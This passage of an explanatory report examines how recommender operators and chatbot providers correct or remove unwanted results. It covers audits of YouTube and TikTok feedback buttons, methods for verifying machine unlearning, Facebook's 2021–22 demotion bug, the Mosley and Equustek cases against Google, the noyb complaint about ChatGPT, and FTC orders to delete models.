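The second audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, ICWSM 2024), used programs instead of real viewers to run 140 YouTube accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then tried 40 times to remove the topic, using the same method each time. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a playing video before the account watched the videos, after it watched them and after the removal attempts.

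Watching raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. "Not interested" then worked best, cutting the share from 18% to 0% for the alt-right, from 42% to 2% for criticism of religion, from 28% to 10% for the left and from 26% to 2% for the right. The table compares the average changes with Mozilla's results.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Change in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Change beside a playing video (Liu and colleagues) |
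|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | −88% | −9% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% | −20% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% | −2% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 12% (any dislike) | −45% | +24% |
| Dislike a recommended video | – | −30% | −17% |
| Watch neutral news instead | – | −38% | −1% |
| Do nothing | Baseline | +32% | −2% |

Only "not interested" and the channel button produced a statistically significant fall on the homepage for all four topics. Each combination of topic and method had just five accounts, or 50 homepage recommendations, so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance. The 32% rise for accounts that did nothing gives an idea of the noise.

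Deleting the watch history worked better for some topics than for others. An account that deleted 40 videos had removed nearly everything it had watched on the topic. The left and alt-right topics then disappeared from the homepage, but the share for criticism of religion fell only from 32% to 24%, still twice what it had been before the account watched anything.

None of the changes in the recommendations beside a playing video was significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend more on the video being played than on anything the user did earlier. The researchers always took this measurement while the accounts were playing a video on the unwanted topic. Mozilla also found that feedback had less effect in the sidebar than on the homepage.

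The same paper includes a survey of American adults who use YouTube. After weighting the answers by age and gender, the researchers estimated that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone (94%) knew about the dislike button, one of the weaker methods in both audits. Mozilla's experiment suggests that people give more feedback when they can see a button for it. Volunteers who could see Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who couldn't. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people clicked very often. It was significant when the researchers left out people with more than 50 clicks, which lowered the rates to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos.

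### Why "not interested" prevented 11% in one study and 88% in the other

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the number of clicks and the amount of other viewing on each account. The automated accounts had little history beyond 40 videos on a single topic, and afterwards they only tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. A volunteer might reject one war video after years of watching, then go on watching the news. If a click is only a training example or a small change to the history, it should affect an automated account's recommendations far more than a volunteer's.

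The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a topic remained on the homepage immediately after the last click. Mozilla counted similar videos for weeks and included the sidebar, where feedback has less effect.

This may also explain why the ranking of the buttons changed. When someone rejects one video, the most similar ones often come from the same channel, so blocking the channel removes many of them. A political topic, however, is spread over many channels. After the accounts had watched left-wing videos, 26% of their homepage recommendations came from left-wing channels they had never watched and 2% from left-wing channels they had watched. Blocking channels one at a time leaves most of these recommendations in place. After 40 attempts, nearly all the remaining recommendations on the topic came from channels the accounts had not blocked.

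Mozilla's figure is therefore the better estimate of what an occasional click does for an ordinary user, while the 88% is closer to what a determined user with a short history could achieve on the homepage. Both figures describe YouTube in 2022, and there seems to be no later independent test of the same buttons.

### TikTok's button in 2026

More recently, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using automated accounts in the mobile app. They cloned an account by recording the data it sent to TikTok about the videos it watched, then sending the same data from new accounts. This produced several accounts with the same viewing history, which could behave differently from then on.

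In a first experiment, accounts that had watched cooking videos each saw 200 more videos, with two accounts per method. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. The accounts that used the button had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so TikTok evidently gave the click more weight than the viewing.

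The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on three topics. After skipping or rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts began watching it again. The researchers recorded a relapse if one of these accounts was shown significantly more of the topic than an account that kept skipping or rejecting it.

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
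| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) summarised this as unwanted topics coming back within minutes once a user stops clicking. That slightly overstates the finding, because the accounts where a topic came back had also started watching every video on it. Someone who does that may have changed their mind, but they may also be a gambler struggling to resist that evening. A filter would have kept blocking the topic, which the button sometimes failed to do. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the outlet that a button that does not work as advertised is a "dark pattern", a deceptive design that breaks EU law. TikTok did not answer the outlet's request for comment.

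Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users may see different results, because the study's accounts never liked, shared or followed anything and had no second interest to replace the first. The 2025 paper *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

A Washington Post analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), covered 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 Americans who had donated their TikTok histories. Undoing the effect of one fully watched video took an average of 1.3 skips for cats or politics, but 2.2 for mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete. The analysis compared how many videos on a topic people saw in the 50 before and the 50 after each view or skip, so it can't separate the effect of the skip from other things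 they did at the time. It also did not measure the "not interested" button, which one user with obsessive compulsive disorder said had stopped working for her.

### Topic lists, resets and written requests

Operators now offer controls that apply to a subject instead of a single video. TikTok's "Manage Topics" menu lets people adjust how much they see of 12 subjects. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that mental health is not among them. TikTok also lets users block keywords and reset their feed. A keyword block is a filter, so it misses some unwanted videos and blocks some harmless ones. A reset discards everything the system has learned about a user's tastes, so Ana would lose what it had learned about her interest in pans as well as wine. A reset also wouldn't remove a popular topic entirely. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, cooking videos made up 8.5% of what an account with no viewing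 history received.

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025. It shows users an AI-written summary of their interests and a list of topics, and lets them boost, mute or add topics (Hypebeast, *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels*, 2025). Search Engine Land notes that the listed topics come from each person's recent activity, whereas TikTok's menu offers everyone the same general categories. In June 2026 Instagram extended the control to its main feed, but users still can't use it to request more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026).

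Meta, which owns Instagram, says that recommendations change in real time after a user edits the list (reported in Telegraph.ng's *Meta gives Instagram users new algorithm controls*). Ana could not tell from the speed of the change alone whether muting "wine" removes every post about wine or only makes such posts rarer.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can request changes to their feed by publishing a post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the effect lasts three days. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine that the feed should ideally change within minutes and that posts shown because of a request carry a note explaining why. The main model learns a lasting preference only if the user engages with a lot of those posts.

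Dear Algo is therefore a temporary override. It works well for avoiding spoilers for a television series but poorly for Ana, who would have to renew her request about 120 times a year, each time in a public post about not wanting to see alcohol. Her request to see less of something also gives her nothing to engage with, so by Hayes's account it is unclear how the main model would learn from it.

No published independent study appears to have tested Your Algorithm, Dear Algo, Manage Topics, TikTok's reset, Pinterest's feed controls or the "not interested" button on X.

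## Checking a correction and keeping it in force

Suppose the shop has made its correction and Ana's front page shows no wine. This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because wine may still appear on the next page or in an email, or return after the next training run.

### Six tests

The shop should start with the result Ana complained about and work outwards, since an early failure often explains the later ones.

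| Test | What to check for Ana | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The named result | The wine is gone from every position she can scroll to | The change hasn't reached the live system, perhaps because the shop stores her recommendations in advance, or a penalty was too weak |
| Reworded queries and copies | Other listings and pack sizes of the same wine are gone too | The rule matches only one identifier or one form of words |
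| Similar items | Gin and newly added bottles are gone, but decanters can still appear | If drinks remain, the category has gaps or the edit didn't generalise; if decanters have vanished, the correction is too broad |
| Unaffected users and items | Ben still sees wine, and Ana still sees pans | The rule applies to everyone, or the edit changed shared parameters |
| Other surfaces | Related products and emails contain no alcohol, but a search for "white wine for risotto" still finds wine | A different model, index or stored list supplies that surface |
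| After the next retraining | All the earlier tests give the same results | The old purchases are still in the log, or training overwrote the edit |

The shop should also run the first five tests before it changes anything. If Ana's emails never contained alcohol, a pass afterwards is not evidence that the correction worked.

To check whether a correction has affected other customers, the shop needs to know how much their pages normally vary. If two of Ben's ten products usually change between visits and five change after the correction, the correction has probably affected him. The shop should first check customers whose embeddings resemble Ana's, because the correction is most likely to spill over to them and a random sample would include few of them.

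It also helps to record how the model ranks products before any filter acts. If the model ranks wine third and the page shows it, the filter has failed. If the page doesn't show it, Ana has what she asked for, but only while the filter works.

### How much 300 clean checks show

Suppose a tester loads 300 pages and finds no wine. If wine appears on a share p of all pages, the probability of missing it every time is

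(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. At that rate, a million requests would still produce 10,000 pages with wine. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same limit.

| Independent checks, no appearances | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Appearances in a million requests at that rate |
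|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The checks have to be independent. If a tester loads ten pages from each of 30 accounts and each account gets the same products every time, the 300 pages count as only 30 checks. If none of them finds a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The checks also have to resemble real requests, because a test in March will miss wine that appears only in the Christmas promotions.

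The shop has less need to sample because it logs what it shows and can search every page Ana has loaded since the correction.

In the spam case, the right rate is above zero. For the promoted products in the beauty data, it was 0.072%, or about one list in 1,400. A tester who sees 300 lists without the blender can't tell a good correction from a ban. At the right rate, the tester would need about 4,200 lists for a 95% chance of seeing the blender at least once.

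### Why comparison with a retrained model settles little

None of these tests shows whether Ana's purchases still influence the model. One check is to retrain the model without them and measure how far the corrected model is from the retrained one. Lubitzsch and colleagues warn in *ERASE* that a large distance is inconclusive, because randomness in training can produce equally valid retrained models that are far from each other.

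Lubitzsch and colleagues' later experiment with hair-loss products gives an idea of the size of this effect. They measured how often each model showed these products to users who had made no request. The original model's rate, before any deletion, differed from the retrained model's by 0.70 percentage points on average, although the retrained rate was only 2.8%. The deletion was tiny, so most of that gap probably came from chance. After they applied their own method, NAU, the gap was 0.67 points, so this measure barely distinguishes the corrected model from the uncorrected one.

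A shop can make the comparison fairer by training several reference models. If any two of their top-ten lists share seven products on average, a corrected model that shares seven with each of them is within the normal range. This requires several full retrainings, which approximate unlearning was meant to avoid, so it makes more sense for checking a method occasionally than for checking every request.

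Most outsiders can't make such comparisons. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides the methods into tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its parameters. The parameter tests often require internal access.

Even full access to the parameters would not prove that the data are gone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that an operator could keep its old model and produce a plausible record of having trained it without the deleted data. Training programs usually average the slope of the loss over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the earlier example with one parameter θ, the slope for a number x is θ − x. A batch containing 2 and 10 has an average slope of θ − 6, and so does a batch containing 5 and 7. An operator asked to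 delete the 10 could replace the first batch with the second in its records. The training steps and the final model would be identical, and the records would not contain the 10.

Thudi and colleagues found close substitutes of this kind for standard models and datasets. The substitutes didn't match perfectly, but an auditor who repeats the training has to allow for small differences anyway, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. They concluded that the only claim an operator can support with evidence is that it ran a particular unlearning procedure.

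*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes supporting that claim with cryptography. The operator first computes a proof that it trained the model on a certain dataset. After a deletion, it proves that it carried out the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted record is absent from the new dataset. The method works for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. Ana would know from such a proof that a specific record is gone, but the shop could still hold the same purchase under an old customer number. She also wouldn't know from the proof what her page will show.

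### What a failed attack leaves open

Researchers often test unlearning with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a record was in the training data. For example, an unusually high score for Ana and a certain wine may show that the model learned from her purchase. Lubitzsch and colleagues point out that a successful attack indicates that unlearning failed, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attack was weak.

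Zhang and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from a failed attack, writing that their results confirm that their method "effectively erases forgotten data". They tested it with LightGCN on a million film ratings. The attack was right 97% of the time against the original model, 48% after the method had handled the deletion of 1% of interactions, and 64% after it had handled the deletion of 10%. But the method only lowers some scores and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker in this test had both the raw and the lowered scores, so an attacker who ignored the lowered scores should have done about as well as before.

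Averages can hide successful attacks too. Suppose 1,000 customers have deleted purchases, and an attack can only guess for 990 of them but always identifies the ten who bought something rare. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, close to chance, even though those ten have no protection. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found that most tests make this mistake because they average over randomly chosen records. They instead attacked vulnerable records one at a time, using comparison models trained with and without each one.

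Against a gradient-ascent unlearning method, their attack recognised at least 20% of the deleted images they targeted and up to 54% of the deleted text sequences, while wrongly flagging 1% of records that had never been in the training data. Guessing at that error rate would have recognised 1% of the deleted records. The models classified images or generated text, so the percentages may not apply to recommenders. Still, the only buyer of an obscure wine is probably also easier to detect than one of thousands who bought a popular one.

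Naderloui and colleagues also separate two questions that other tests tend to merge: whether an attacker can tell a deleted record from one that was never used, and whether the model now treats the record as a retrained model would. Lowering a deleted item's score too far can make the model fail both tests. If a wine normally scores between 4 and 6 for customers like Ana but scores −20 for her, an attacker can infer that she had something deleted.

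*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) instead tests the deleted records as a group. The test needs no comparison models or labelled data, so it takes less work to run than most attacks. It is better suited to checking the removal of a spam campaign with hundreds of fake accounts than the removal of a single purchase.

Before using any attack to test a corrected model, a tester should check that the attack succeeds against the original model and fails against a retrained one. Otherwise, its failure against the corrected model is very little evidence that the correction worked.

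### Local damage and injected data

A correction can also pass a test of overall quality while harming a small group of items. In one case, a model kept 97% of the retrained model's quality overall after spam was removed, but only 87% among items sharing the promoted product's first token. Assuming each user supplied one test case, those items made up roughly 2% of the cases, too few to move the average much.

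Testers can find such damage by reporting results separately for the items and customers closest to the correction. They should choose these groups in advance, because among 100 unharmed groups, about five will by chance appear to have changed at the usual 5% significance level.

The choice of data to delete can make a method look better than it is. Prakash and colleagues added implausible interactions for their test. The genuine data contradict these interactions, so almost any further training on genuine data will help to remove their influence. Further training may instead strengthen the association left by a plausible purchase like Ana's wine.

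The kind of addition also matters. On Amazon fashion data with LightGCN, random additions lowered recall (the share of correct items found in the top ten) by about 24%, while the same number of additions chosen for their low predicted scores lowered it by about 32%. Prakash and colleagues regard the second kind as harder to unlearn. It also does more damage, so a successful method can recover more recall. A score from one kind of addition is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do with the other, or with real requests.

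Forgetting and recommendation quality should also be measured on the same version of the model. Prakash and colleagues show their strongest forgetting after extra training steps that they did not use when measuring quality, although they also show forgetting at the ordinary setting. A shop that combined the best figure from each setting would be reporting results that no single model produced.

### How corrections lapse

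A correction that passes every test today can fail later without anyone deciding to withdraw it. Edits to the model are the most fragile. If the shop trains a new model from scratch on the old logs, the edit is lost. Continuing to train the edited model on those logs only delays the loss. In the first example, the shop moved wine's embedding to (0, 1), which cut Ana's score from 7 to 1. Suppose the shop continues training with the target of 10 and step size of 0.1 from the corkscrew example, and changes only wine's embedding. The first of Ana's 12 old wine purchases in the log raises her score to 5.5, the second to 7.75 and the third to 8.9.

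Filters survive retraining but depend on identifiers and labels, so they can miss a re-uploaded picture or a new wine that staff file under "gifts". Edits aimed at particular tokens can similarly fail if the shop rebuilds its semantic identifiers, because the token that stood for wine may then stand for garden furniture.

The model can relearn the same association from new behaviour, even if the shop has deleted all the old data. This could happen if Ana buys a bottle as a present. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Trattner asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with what the user does afterwards.

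The question applies to the controls that Meta announced for Facebook on 13 October 2026, which accept requests in the user's own words and can change recommendations within the same session. Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so later clicks could outweigh them. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by recording how long Ana's instruction lasts and what would end it. If she has an addiction, one purchase is a poor reason to start showing her wine again. The shop can test this by giving a test account the same instruction, using it to buy a bottle of wine, and checking whether wine is recommended again.

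Repeated edits gradually degrade a model, because each edit starts from a model that already contains the errors of earlier ones. Suppose every edit keeps 99.9% of the previous model's quality. A test that compares each model with the one before it will pass every time, yet quality falls to about 90% after 100 edits and 37% after 1,000. Several methods in *ERASE* deteriorated in this way over a series of requests. The shop should compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the last fully retrained model, and retrain when the gap becomes too large. After retraining, it has to reapply the standing filters and edits.

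### Facebook's failed demotions

An override can also stop working because of a fault in the software around the model. In March 2022 The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* described an internal report on what Facebook's engineers called a "massive ranking failure". Facebook was supposed to suppress dubious posts that outside fact-checkers had reviewed. In October 2021 the engineers noticed that the feed was instead distributing them, increasing views by as much as 30% worldwide. They could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. According to the internal report, the failure had exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks".

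Meta, Facebook's owner, blamed a software bug. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reported that the bug dated from 2019, so it had existed for about two years before anyone noticed its effects. The surges lasted, on and off, for about five months.

Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug and that it had "no meaningful, long-term impact on problematic content" (The Star, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*, 2022). Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that Meta gave no data to support this.

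The two accounts may be compatible, because the figures measure different things. Half is the share of all views exposed to a possible risk, while 30% is the largest increase in views of posts that should have been demoted. If those posts normally accounted for 0.1% of views, a 30% rise would bring them to 0.13%. Meta could call that small, but on a feed with 10 billion views a day, it would mean three million extra views.

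Users could see two ranking faults reported in 2026 for themselves. In July X fixed a problem that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). CNN's *Instagram is sorry it gave users too much Creed* (2026) reported that in October Instagram blamed a glitch for suggesting the same song by the rock band Creed as the soundtrack to many posts. A failed demotion is harder to notice, because few users know which posts the operator meant to hide from them.

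Facebook's engineers discovered that a demotion had failed through a surge in misinformation, but such a surge also depends on how much misinformation people post. An operator could detect this kind of fault sooner by testing the demotion directly. Every hour, it could rank the same posts in a copy of the live system, with and without the label that triggers the penalty, without showing them to anyone. If the label makes no difference to the posts' positions, the demotion has stopped working.

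## Operators' claims of infeasibility in court and before regulators

An operator can also refuse a request outright, saying that the correction is impossible or too costly. If the dispute goes to court or to a regulator, outsiders can question that claim, but they have done so thoroughly in only a few cases. The fullest records come from two disputes over Google Search. Both concern overrides, in which the claimants wanted Google to remove results from its index or block them with a filter. Nobody asked it to change a trained model's parameters.

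### Max Mosley's pictures

In March 2008 the News of the World, a British tabloid, published images from a secretly filmed video of Max Mosley, then president of Formula One's governing body, at a private sex party. Mosley won £60,000 and an injunction against the publisher, but copies had already spread to other websites. Google removed individual pages from its results when his lawyers reported them, but many others remained and new ones kept appearing. Mosley estimated that he had spent well over £500,000 dealing with the consequences online, according to Inforrm, a media law blog. He wanted Google to recognise the pictures and leave them out of its results, whatever page they were on.

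Max Mosley sued Google in three countries. In November 2013 a Paris court ordered Google to filter out nine pictures automatically, as *French court orders Google to block sex party photos* (2013) reported. Google had two months to comply, according to SCL's *Google go down in Paris*. In January 2014 a Hamburg court ordered Google to keep six images off its German site.

The Hamburg judges looked most closely at what Google could do. Google told them no suitable software existed. It said programs such as PhotoDNA, which matches known images of child abuse, and Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter, could do only a small part of what Mosley wanted. It also raised general problems of scale, delay and overblocking. The judges found that Mosley had made a convincing case for image recognition, so Google had to explain in detail why it would not work. Google had discussed only existing programs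 as they were then configured, and had not said that it had tried to improve them.

Google therefore lost the technical argument for lack of detail. The court did not establish that a filter would work, and it expressly left open whether one would be unreasonably expensive or block too much. The translated extracts in *Case Law, Hamburg District Court* come from Crossley, who had represented Mosley against the newspaper's publisher and welcomed the ruling, but they include the court's reservation.

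A year later the dispute reached London, where Google asked the High Court to dismiss the claim without a trial. Google had earlier answered Mosley's formal notices by denying legal responsibility for the data, but it dropped that argument after the *Google Spain* ruling. In *Mosley v Google Inc & Anor* (2015), Mr Justice Mitting recorded that both sides agreed existing technology allowed Google to block individual images "without disproportionate effort or expense", as it already could with child abuse imagery. According to Press Gazette's *High Court refuses Google application*, Mosley's barrister also told the court that Google now accepted it could prevent the images from being indexed.

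This may be compatible with what Google had said in Hamburg, although the two positions appear to conflict. Blocking close copies of a known picture is easier than recognising every cropped or altered version, and Mitting did not specify how much alteration the technology had to handle.

A rough calculation supports the concession for close copies. Google's solicitor put the index at about 30 billion pages. Suppose each page has one picture, and Google compares it with Mosley's nine using the fingerprint of 64 ones and zeros described earlier, for a total of 270 billion comparisons. If up to eight digits may differ and the fingerprints of unrelated pictures are random, about 75 pictures would match by mistake. The true number would be higher, because real pictures would produce more false matches and many pages have several pictures. But even if it were 100 times higher, one person spending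 half a minute on each match could check them all in under two weeks.

In London, Google's remaining objections were legal. European law forbids courts to impose a general obligation to monitor on search engines, and Google argued that Mosley was asking for one. The filter would look for only nine pictures, but to find them it would have to examine every picture in the index. The EU's highest court had ruled out filters that monitor all traffic on a network, yet it had also said that national courts must be able to order measures against further infringements. Mitting did not have enough evidence to decide whether this filter would amount to unlawful monitoring. He held only that Mosley had a viable case, which should go to trial.

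Mosley and Google settled their disputes in all countries in May 2015, before trial and on confidential terms. A Google spokesman told AFP that both sides were satisfied, according to a report carried by The Journal. On the day of the announcement, Google still linked to images from the party, including a video on YouTube, according to Euro2day's *Google and Max Mosley settle sex session images dispute*. Panopticon's *Mosley v Google*, a comment by information lawyers, regretted that the settlement left important questions about search engines' duties unanswered. In 2019 the EU's highest court answered a related question in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, allowing national courts to order a company that hosts posts to remove identical copies of one already found unlawful. But Facebook stored those posts itself, whereas Google was linking to other people's websites.

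### Equustek and the worldwide order

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. It accused its distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink stopped defending the case, left the province and kept selling through a changing set of websites, in breach of several court orders.

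In 2012 Equustek asked Google to remove those websites from its results. Google refused, but offered to remove specific pages if Equustek obtained an order banning Datalink from doing business online. Equustek got the order, and by January 2013 Google had removed 345 pages. This did not work, because Datalink moved its material to new pages on the same sites. Google had also removed the pages only from google.ca, its Canadian site, which Equustek learned months later when its lawyers questioned a Google witness. In June 2014 the British Columbia court ordered Google to remove the whole sites from its results worldwide.

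A rule for a whole site covers every page Datalink adds to it, but not a new site. So Datalink set up new sites, and the court issued nine further orders to cover them.

Google appealed the order to the Supreme Court of Canada and lost seven to two. According to *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Google did not claim that removing the sites would cause it any material inconvenience or significant expense, and it acknowledged that it often altered results in this way, for example after copyright complaints. It argued that it was not a party to the dispute, that the order was neither necessary nor effective, that a Canadian court should not control results in other countries, and that the order threatened freedom of expression.

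The majority replied that most of Datalink's sales were to buyers outside Canada, so an order limited to google.ca would not prevent the harm. They saw little threat to free expression in removing sites that sold goods in defiance of court orders. If the order required Google to break another country's law, Google could ask the British Columbia court to change it.

The two dissenting judges, Côté and Rowe, agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it. They said the order, though formally temporary, gave Equustek so much that the company had little reason to bring its case against Datalink to trial. The order also required continual supervision, since every new site meant another change to the list. In their view, nobody had shown that it worked. Buyers could still reach Datalink through other search engines, links, emails or bookmarks, and Equustek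 could have pursued Datalink's assets in France or sought orders against internet providers.

Smith, in *Worldwide search de-indexing orders*, raises a different objection, that the majority overlooked people abroad by asking only whether Google would break a foreign law. An order can limit what those people can find without requiring Google to break any law there. He adds that Equustek's rights may not have been worldwide. One of its claims was that Datalink passed off its goods as Equustek's, and a company has rights under that kind of claim only in countries where it does business.

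A month after losing in Canada, Google sued Equustek in California. Equustek did not take part. In November 2017, in *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. The court relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. The judge did not decide whether the order also violated the constitutional right to free speech. He made the ruling final in December. Google had by then complied with the Canadian order, so feasibility was not in dispute.

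Google went back to the Supreme Court of British Columbia and asked it to cancel or change its order. In *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018), Mr Justice Smith refused. He reasoned that no American law prohibited Google from removing the sites, so the order did not force it to break one. He also noted that when Google first opposed the order in 2014, it had not suggested that blocking the sites would violate Californian law.

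Google now also had a technical argument for a narrower order. It had begun to choose results by the searcher's location instead of the version of the site they visited, so a block for Canada would reach nearly everyone there. The judge called this at best a partial answer, because most of Datalink's customers were outside Canada.

Smith also rejected the argument that the order was ineffective because Datalink was still selling online. He thought Datalink's constant efforts to get around the order showed that the order was having an effect. This is reasonable evidence that the removals hurt Datalink, but it doesn't show how many sales they prevented. Smith left that question to the trial of Equustek's main claim, which had just begun.

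### The wrong birth date in ChatGPT

Operators' refusals to correct a trained model itself have received much less scrutiny. In the best-known example, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024 that the chatbot ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Noyb's founder, the lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

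According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI admitted that it could not correct the false information and described factual accuracy as "an area of active research". heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as Schrems's name, but only by blocking all information about him. These accounts all come from noyb's complaint, and no authority appears to have tested them.

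OpenAI's denial is more convincing for the model than for the whole service. Researchers could already edit single facts in language models in 2024, but such edits can disturb other answers, and OpenAI may not have trusted them in a product with millions of users. However, instead of acting on Schrems's name alone, a filter could check the finished answer and remove any date of birth given for him, although it would miss some wordings. OpenAI might also have given the model the correct date in an instruction whenever someone asked about him. The authority could have asked for an experiment to test whether either method would have worked reliably.

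A shop or search engine could not use OpenAI's explanation to justify refusing to hide a result, because ranking systems, unlike chatbots, choose from a fixed list of items. This is true even of recommenders that generate identifiers. The shop can remove a bottle of wine from Ana's page without hiding everything else about wine. ChatGPT composes its answers word by word, so OpenAI has no catalogue entry to remove for the wrong date.

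The law does not clearly separate web search from the model itself. In August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings stricter rules, according to Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026). The classification makes sense for a service that also searches the web, but it does not make a fact stored in the model easier to change.

The complaint has moved slowly. In September 2024 the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to a unit that handles such cases. In December 2025, noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending after 19 months. No decision seems to have been published in 2026 either.

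Other European cases against OpenAI have not settled the matter. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, authorities in several countries began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, and Poland's acted on a complaint about invented biographical details. The forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but that the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

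A later complaint could force a regulator to distinguish hiding an answer from changing the model. It arose after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered two of his children. noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops producing such results. The Irish authority took the lead in this case too, and the case was still pending as of the last update on noyb's site.

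### What European law says about erasure from models

Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some cases, their data erased. A company normally has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. This would usually leave time for the weekly or monthly retraining that companies described in the *ERASE* interviews. But the regulation does not mention trained models, so how it applies to them depends largely on whether their parameters count as personal data.

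Regulators differ on whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. On this view, people can demand corrections to a system's inputs and outputs but have no claim against the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the European Data Protection Board was less sweeping, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting people's data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. If a company developed a model unlawfully, they can order it to erase part of the training data or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, all the training data or the model.

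Part of the answer seems easier for a recommender like the shop's than for a chatbot. Ana's embedding belongs to her account and describes her tastes, so it is very likely personal data, and the shop can find and delete it. Her purchases also slightly affected the corkscrew's embedding. If nobody could work back from those numbers to Ana, the shop would have a good argument that they are not her data. The Hamburg view and the EDPB's could both lead to that result. But the argument would fail for the earlier wine with only one buyer if an attacker could detect her purchase from the wine's embedding or scores.

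The law may also change. In September 2026, noyb's *AI* (2026) criticised a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the EU Council that noyb said would put AI companies' commercial interests above people's fundamental rights. Negotiations were continuing, and noyb was campaigning against the proposal.

### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have had companies delete models, which avoids the question of how to take data out of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading customers about its use of face recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos.

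The FTC has since applied the same remedy to other kinds of data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any models or algorithms built with that data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images it had gathered for a face recognition system in its shops and the algorithms developed from them. It also agreed to stop using such systems for surveillance for five years.

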